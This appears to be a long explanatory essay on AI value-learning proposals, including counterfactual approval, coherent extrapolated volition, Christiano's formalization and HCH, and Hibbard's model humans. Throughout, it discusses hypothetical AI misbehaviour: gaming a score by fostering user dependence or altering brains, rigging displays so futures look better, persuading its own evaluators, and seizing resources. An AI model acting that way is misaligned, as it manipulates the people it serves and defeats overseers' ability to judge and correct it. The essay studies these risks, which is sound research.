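EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total rating of the policy by a person in cognitive state θ. A state is reachable if some policy could lead to it. The full objective, ParetoUD, picks a policy from this set that no other policy in it beats. To beat it, another policy would have to be at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

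The rule extends an idea from the ethics of nudging. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can change that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability also requires their approval in every other state the AI could put them in.

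The rule can allow useful help. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor either way. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but every possible Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which one.

Most cases don't work out as well. Inaction is the only policy that qualifies for Bob, Derek, and Diana, who may or may not want her AI trainer to nudge her off the sofa. A single objecting self can block a policy, however slight the objection and however much the other selves would gain.

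A version of a person that nobody would want to create can also veto what the AI does. If an AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of Bob can veto a warning about conspiracy theories, even if the AI never creates him. A more persuasive AI could create more versions of a person, so more of them can object. The veto is a sensible precaution when the AI tries to change someone's politics, but it also blocks warnings that nearly everyone would be glad to have.

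Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. The bounded-influence condition Kanwal and Tran proposed in 2026 is less strict than constrained real-time reward because it allows a limited distance from the path a person would have taken, rather than none.

### What inaction means for an AI in daily use

All these methods need a baseline, which is easiest to define before anyone has used the AI. For a woman who has talked to a therapy chatbot every evening for two years, inaction could mean that the chatbot goes silent tonight. She would probably be distressed, and might prefer almost anything it did to silence. The more she depends on it, the more of its possible actions would count as improvements on inaction. If developers reset the baseline every month, the chatbot could gain freedom to act by making her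 more dependent.

Inaction could also mean she had never used the chatbot. Her dependence would then no longer count in its favour, but somebody would have to work out how she would have spent the two years. She might have seen a human therapist, confided in her sister or become worse, and she might judge the chatbot differently in each case.

Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain posts have a similar problem choosing a baseline. They have compared platforms' feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, with other recommenders, with random posts and with no platform at all. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

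Removing an AI from one person's life leaves it in everyone else's. The woman's sister may use the same chatbot and pass on its advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed this problem with oracles. If people respond to a hidden answer by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first has to predict a world in which they read the second one's answer, so its own answers are no longer free of an oracle's influence. To predict what a person would approve of without any AI influence, developers would have to imagine a society without AI, and much else about that person's life would have been different there.

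### Who people would be without the AI

A person whom an AI hasn't influenced may still have been badly influenced by something else. Suppose that, without his AI assistant, a man would have spent the spring watching a channel that convinced him the moon landings were fake. The assistant could show him good evidence that they were real. Natural-shifts reward would score this action by the ratings he would have given after watching the channel, when he might have resented being shown the evidence. His ratings from before the spring would have been a better guide.

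Ignorance causes a similar problem. Without her AI tutor, Ana would still think that university was not for people like her. If the objective uses the ratings she would have given in that case, the tutor gets little credit for changing her mind, even if she later thrives at university. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing natural-shifts reward means giving up on helping people improve on the path they would have taken anyway.

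Developers could correct for this by giving the predicted Ana more facts, or by leaving the channel out of the man's predicted spring. Both corrections seem justified, but they require developers to decide which influences on a person were bad, a decision that counterfactual approval was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Checking the prediction

Nobody can ask the uninfluenced owner whether the prediction about her is right. A company could withhold its assistant from a random group of customers and compare them with the rest, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke hide some of their oracle's answers. The comparison would show how the assistant changes customers on average, but not how any one customer would have developed without it. Natural-shifts reward needs that individual information if the assistant is to treat her as an individual.

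Path-specific objectives are even harder to check. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the effects these objectives rely on without further assumptions. To score a year of bookkeeping, an experimenter would need an owner whose accounts came from a year with the assistant and whose opinions came from a year without it. Developers can combine the two in a simulation, but the result depends on the assumptions they built into it.

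In their 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues could check their predictions because they had simulated the users. They trained a model on past choices and used it both to train recommenders and to estimate the sum of the three measures. For a recommender with the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure 15.52. For one without it, the estimate was 7.17 and the true figure only 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated how harmful the second one was.

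Researchers could check whether such a model predicts real users' choices, but not whether it has their preferences right. The model infers preferences from choices by assuming how the two are linked, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents means that choices alone can't confirm that assumption. Kanwal and Tran add that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so the predicted rating may also depend on how the imaginary interviewer phrases the question.

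The evidence will probably get worse as more people use AI. A model of how people develop without an assistant has to learn from people who don't have one. Once most people have one, the rest will be unusual in other ways, and their friends and colleagues will have assistants too.

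## Deriving the verdict of long reflection

Once nearly everyone has an AI assistant, developers will struggle to predict who people would have been without one. They can avoid that question by describing a process of reflection, such as a year of study in good company, and defining the target as whatever a person would conclude at the end. The AI estimates that conclusion without anyone going through the process, much as an engineer estimates how a bridge would behave under a load it will never carry.

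The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, because it specifies what is good by saying how to find out. The proposals range from a few hours of one person's thought to the future moral growth of humanity, but they share four steps:

1. Model a person, or many people, well enough to predict their judgements.
2. Specify the conditions in which the modelled people reflect.
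3. Define what counts as their verdict.
4. Have the AI act on its best estimate of that verdict.

If the first step uses people as they were before the AI acted, the AI can't raise its score by changing them afterwards. But reflection may change the modelled people too, and the AI may estimate their verdict badly.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, roughly what he would choose if he understood the situation, is to take box B. CEV is the volition of humankind, and Yudkowsky defines it in eight clauses.

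| Clause | What it asks for | Example or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Correct the person's facts | Fred asks for box B |
| Thought faster | Give the person more time and better reasoning | After another week's thought, someone finds a simpler way to reach a banana |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Count how people want to change | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing |
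| Had grown up farther together | Let people influence each other | Nobody reflects alone in a padded cell |
| Converges rather than diverges | Leave options open where future choices are unpredictable | Humanity may not yet have made the decisions that matter |
| Cohere rather than interfere | Weigh how strong and clear wishes are, as well as how many people share them | A strong, clear wish of 10% may outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60% |
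| Extrapolated as we wish | Let people say which of their desires should count | Fred may want his hatred left out |
| Interpreted as we wish | Let the process rewrite or replace itself | People may prefer something other than CEV |

New facts, new arguments and self-knowledge can all change a verdict. In an example from *Normative extrapolated volition*, someone gives up revenge after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In another, someone wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, until a printout of their emotions shows that they are bitter towards the people who wear them.

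Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means the verdict is unpredictable. Muddle means the person contradicts themselves, as when they would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the person as they are now. An AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the distance is great. If there were an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

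Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that these rules belonged in the first version. CEV is meant to work out what people would want to run next, and requiring broad agreement could make a bad first version hard to replace. For a similar reason, he extrapolates humanity together instead of each person separately. Separate extrapolations could never rewrite the rules that connect them, so he starts with a collective process, which can still decide to split into individual ones.

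He defends including everyone with a thought experiment about terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want not to ruin the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless. They would accept only advice that they would also want him to follow, such as to assume that they might be badly wrong and to extrapolate from all of humanity. He then follows this advice himself. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, addresses a cynic's objection that any target is selfish because some programmer chose it. It replies that a programmer can still do better than becoming God-Emperor of Earth.

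### One person with an unlimited computer

CEV describes a kind of reflection, but not in terms that a program could use. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to define a reflective process exactly. Christiano did not think his proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

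He discussed the definition with readers in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. It works as follows:

1. Collect data from one person's brain, and define H as a mathematical model that explains the data.
2. Define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed. A version of Python that never runs out of memory would do.
3. Let H use T for as long as H likes. H can run simulations, make copies of themselves and build a whole society to share the work.
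4. Define U as the number that this process eventually outputs.
5. Build an AI that acts so as to make U as high as possible.

For the last step to work, the AI's behaviour has to affect U. H can arrange this by using T to simulate the AI and its world, then outputting a higher number the better the simulated AI behaves. The simulated AI makes the same choices as the real one, so the real one maximizes U by choosing as H would want.

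No real computer could carry out this process, but the AI only has to reason about it. Without simulating anyone, we can guess that H would give a low number to a world where the AI tortured people. Christiano hopes that an AI able to follow our reasoning would reach the same conclusion.

A commenter showed how an exact definition could still be useless to an AI. Suppose the developers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the data that nobody can reverse in practice. An unlimited computer could still recover the data, so U is unchanged and torture still lowers it. But an AI running on real computers can no longer learn anything about H from the definition. Christiano suggested that an AI could borrow people's understanding of each other, or ask them. The commenter doubted that it could ask anything useful, since nobody knew how to formalise a word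 like "torture". Today's language models weaken this doubt, because they can discuss torture without a formal definition. But an AI would still have to connect what people tell it to U, which is defined by brain data and an imaginary computer.

The AI might also do harm before it knew what U favoured. Computing power would help it find out, so it might start seizing resources with no idea whom it should avoid hurting. Another participant replied that an AI able to work out that it should take over the world could probably also work out that it should not destroy the world in the process. That participant was more worried that an AI with ordinary computing power would fail to do anything at all.

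### Hibbard's model humans

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the modelled people a much smaller role. They look at a possible future and rate it from 0 to 1. Hibbard thinks that people can't write down their own values accurately, but that an AI could learn to predict how they would rate many specific situations.

He divides the work between two AIs. The first watches people and builds a model of them and their surroundings, but takes no actions. To learn how people respond to an AI, it watches them talk to simple assistants that each deal with only one person. The second AI acts, using the model to predict each possible future and asking the modelled people to rate it. Parents or guardians answer for young children.

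In Hibbard's first formula, the modelled people rate the future they would be living in. The AI could score well by operating on everyone's brain so that they would be pleased with anything. His corrected formula takes the judges from the moment when the AI was created:

u(future) = (1/n) × Σ r_d(future)

where n is the number of people and r_d is the rating that person d, as they were at that moment, gives after exploring the future through an interactive display.

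The AI's later actions can't affect these judges, but the judges also never correct the mistakes they had on the starting date. Carroll and colleagues' initial reward has the same problem. Hibbard's full formula allows judges from a later date, but by then the AI will have had time to influence them.

The judges also reflect little. Each explores a short stretch of the future and has limited time to answer, so someone who toured the town might never learn that its reservoirs were running dry. The acting AI supplies the software that turns the future into pictures and sound. Developers would need to freeze that software in advance, because an AI that could adjust it could win higher ratings by making the future look better than it is.

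### A person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano later defined a kind of reflection in which nobody has to think for long. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a machine that answers each question exactly as a person named Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this setup HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and said it was the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

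Hugh has to break each question into smaller ones, because if he just passes it on, the copies never produce an answer. In one commenter's example, Hugh is trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. He sees that he could prove it if he knew that three smaller claims, A, B and C, were true, so he asks about each. The copy who gets A may split it again. Eventually some copies get claims simple enough to prove on their own, and they pass the proofs back up.

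Another reader asked what such a system could do with ten levels, if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. It would contain 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ copies, or about 1.1 billion, thinking for about three million years in total. Christiano guessed that this could take a suitable person from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, if the copies could also refer to material without reading all of it. The reader wasn't sure, since one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

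Developers could approximate HCH with a program P that predicts what a person would say after consulting P. This will usually be less accurate than predicting the ideal HCH directly, but developers can train P by letting real people consult it and recording what they say. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* explains that developers cannot use conventional methods to train a program to match the ideal HCH, because nobody can observe the ideal HCH's verdict and so there is no feedback to train on.

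### How long reflection changes the thinker

Reflection can change what people value as well as what they know. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* compared the 2012 proposal to kidnapping someone and locking them in a box for life to answer a moral question. The commenter argued that after ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would start by making a pleasant place to work and creating companions.

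Pleasant conditions create other risks. The person might create an attractive companion and never work on the question. The new society's values might also drift, and one commenter thought preventing this was far too hard for the one person who starts the society. Another pointed out that if human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to look after them instead of us.

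Christiano himself raised the further problem that people who found an infinitely powerful computer in front of them would soon realise they were hypothetical. He expected this to change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter.

For approval-direction, Christiano came to prefer a milder standard: what someone would say after a few hours at their desk in completely normal conditions, since that person only has to judge an action. But in *Indirect decision theory*, he notes that maximising the expected value of the resulting world may be a useful principle for organising an AI, and he is unsure whether maximising a rating of the AI's actions could replace that principle.

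More recently, he has suggested handing the judgement down a chain of future people who live ordinary lives under an AI's protection. Each would say what they want the AI to do next, and ideally none of them could tell that they were helping to define its goal. He concedes that people might favour whichever future they live in, and so keep quiet about what had gone wrong on the way there.

A few hours of reflection would leave most prejudices intact. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate far enough to find practices that seem normal now but that people will later see as crimes, as they came to see slavery. No length of reflection can both fully protect people's present values and let them outgrow their worst ones.

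Some people don't want further reflection to change their values. A question about *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many of these games reward people for locking in their views against further reflection. This is a problem for CEV's seventh clause, which lets people say how the AI should extrapolate them. If the AI respects a wish for no further reflection, it preserves whatever views the person's social circle rewarded, but if it ignores the wish, it reflects on behalf of someone who refused.

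### Persuasion inside the process

The modelled people can also encounter manipulation while they reflect. One of Paul Christiano's readers asked about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Suppose every copy of Hugh gets this text from the copy below. Each copy then repeats it, as Hugh would in that position, so the system satisfies the definition of HCH. A system in which every copy answers sensibly also satisfies it. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition may have several solutions, and that developers would have to work to rule out the bad ones.

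One way is to give each question a number that counts down to zero, when Hugh has to answer without help. Nobody hands the last copy a brainwashing text, so the text can't survive merely because everyone repeats it. But one of a billion copies might still think of a harmful argument and pass it to the copy that asked the question. Hugh could protect himself by refusing to read anything he finds suspicious. Christiano notes that the more guarded people are, the less their system can do, and he leaves open whether a careful person could make it both capable and faithful to their judgement.

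The AI being scored could also persuade H. In the 2012 proposal, H may want to simulate the AI to decide what score to give it. If H also reads what the simulated AI writes, the AI could try to persuade H to set a target that is easy to meet. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* called this a reverse AI box problem, because the people inside have to keep the AI out. They can do so at first by taking no input from it, but H can control the AI in detail only by examining it closely. The proposal therefore still depends on H to resist the AI's influence in a simulation, even though it removes that influence over real people's ratings.

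CEV has no simple barrier of this kind, since the people it extrapolates grow up together and persuade each other. Yudkowsky expects the process to leave out some social forces, such as a search for the most appealing trash television. But someone has to decide which influences resemble trash television and which resemble moral education. Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists requires the same decision.

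### Whether the simulated people matter

An AI that modelled people in enough detail might create conscious beings. It could then harm them by making them reflect for centuries, or by deleting them when it had its answer. H would face the same problem if H tried to find our world by simulating every possible one. Doing so would also create worlds full of suffering, and a decent person might refuse.

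Yudkowsky replies that people can predict each other without creating new people in their heads. An AI could likewise predict only the general features of a verdict. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on some proposal, without knowing what any one person would say. Christiano's AI also reasons about H without running H.

Both replies lower the risk by making the model less detailed, and so probably less accurate about individuals. Yudkowsky worries that an AI forbidden to simulate conscious beings might also be systematically wrong about certain moral questions, including which simulations count as conscious.

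### When the verdicts differ

Full information may not make people agree, and Yudkowsky's process doesn't guarantee a kind outcome. He thinks it possible that only 20% of people would be kind after reflection. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, or exclude the 20% from later votes. He still refuses to build in a list of rights, because he thinks that if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong, and that fixing the result in advance would amount to taking over the world. He guesses that the process itself would produce a bill of rights.

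The choice of starting procedure may also affect the result. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting versions of CEV might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Carlsmith's argument about indeterminacy suggests that this will be less reassuring to someone who cares which nice place it is.

One person's verdicts can differ too. crazy88 and a co-author argue that a parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections to ideal advisors. An AI would simulate versions of a person from several starting ages and along several paths of development, then appoint some of them to the parliament to vote and trade. This combines the voices of different ages, which answers the first objection. The parliament also answers the second and third, about amnesia and madness, because nobody has to live several lives and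 then remember them all. It doesn't answer the fourth, that an advisor might think the actual person would be better off dead.

The parliament also has weaknesses. If judging a life requires experiencing it, no member can compare all the possible lives. The choice of members also matters, because some paths of development may drive people mad. If 70% of paths did so and an AI drew five members at random, most members would be mad about 84% of the time. Someone would need a standard of sanity to screen the candidates.

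Commenting on an essay co-written by crazy88, Yudkowsky said that CEV has a different purpose from a philosophical theory. He compares the task to writing a chess program. The programmer needs a test for a winning position that a computer can apply, and telling the program to make wise and well-informed moves doesn't provide one. With that test and unlimited computing power, the program could play perfectly, and with real computers it can approximate perfect play. Similarly, the AI could build a model of how someone decides, separate their aims from their beliefs, replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. In the earlier case of the glass of bleach, the result would be a request for water. Parliaments and ideal advisors appeal to him because they sound like procedures that an AI could compute or approximate.

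This reply is a good defence against the demand that CEV define value, but the comparison with chess is incomplete because the rules of chess determine who has won, while there is no agreed test for a correct verdict of reflection. Yudkowsky admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that it might not yield coherent advice even if we perfected the person's knowledge or ran the model forward.

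### Errors that nobody would notice

When spread and muddle become too large, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. This safeguard can fail because spread only reflects uncertainty that the AI recognises. If the AI trusts a mistaken model of people, the verdict will look clear even when it is wrong.

Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answers only yes or no. The programmers may switch the AI off after a no, but they may not adjust the outcome to their taste. He would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) of influence over the future.

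A good outcome may also horrify the judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to this. In an invented example, 10 of 100 outcomes are faulty, and the judge is horrified by 9 of those and by 54 of the 90 good ones. Only one in seven of the horrifying outcomes is then faulty. Rejecting the outcomes that horrify the judge still helps, because only 1 of the 37 that pass is faulty, but it also rejects most of the good ones.

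Developers can test the milder standard by picking some of an AI's decisions at random, having the person spend a few hours on each, and comparing the person's answers with the AI's predictions. No such test exists for a century of reflection or for the maturity of humankind. Even the short test shows only whether the AI predicts the person correctly. If both overlook the same hidden flaw in a plan, the prediction will still match the person's answer.
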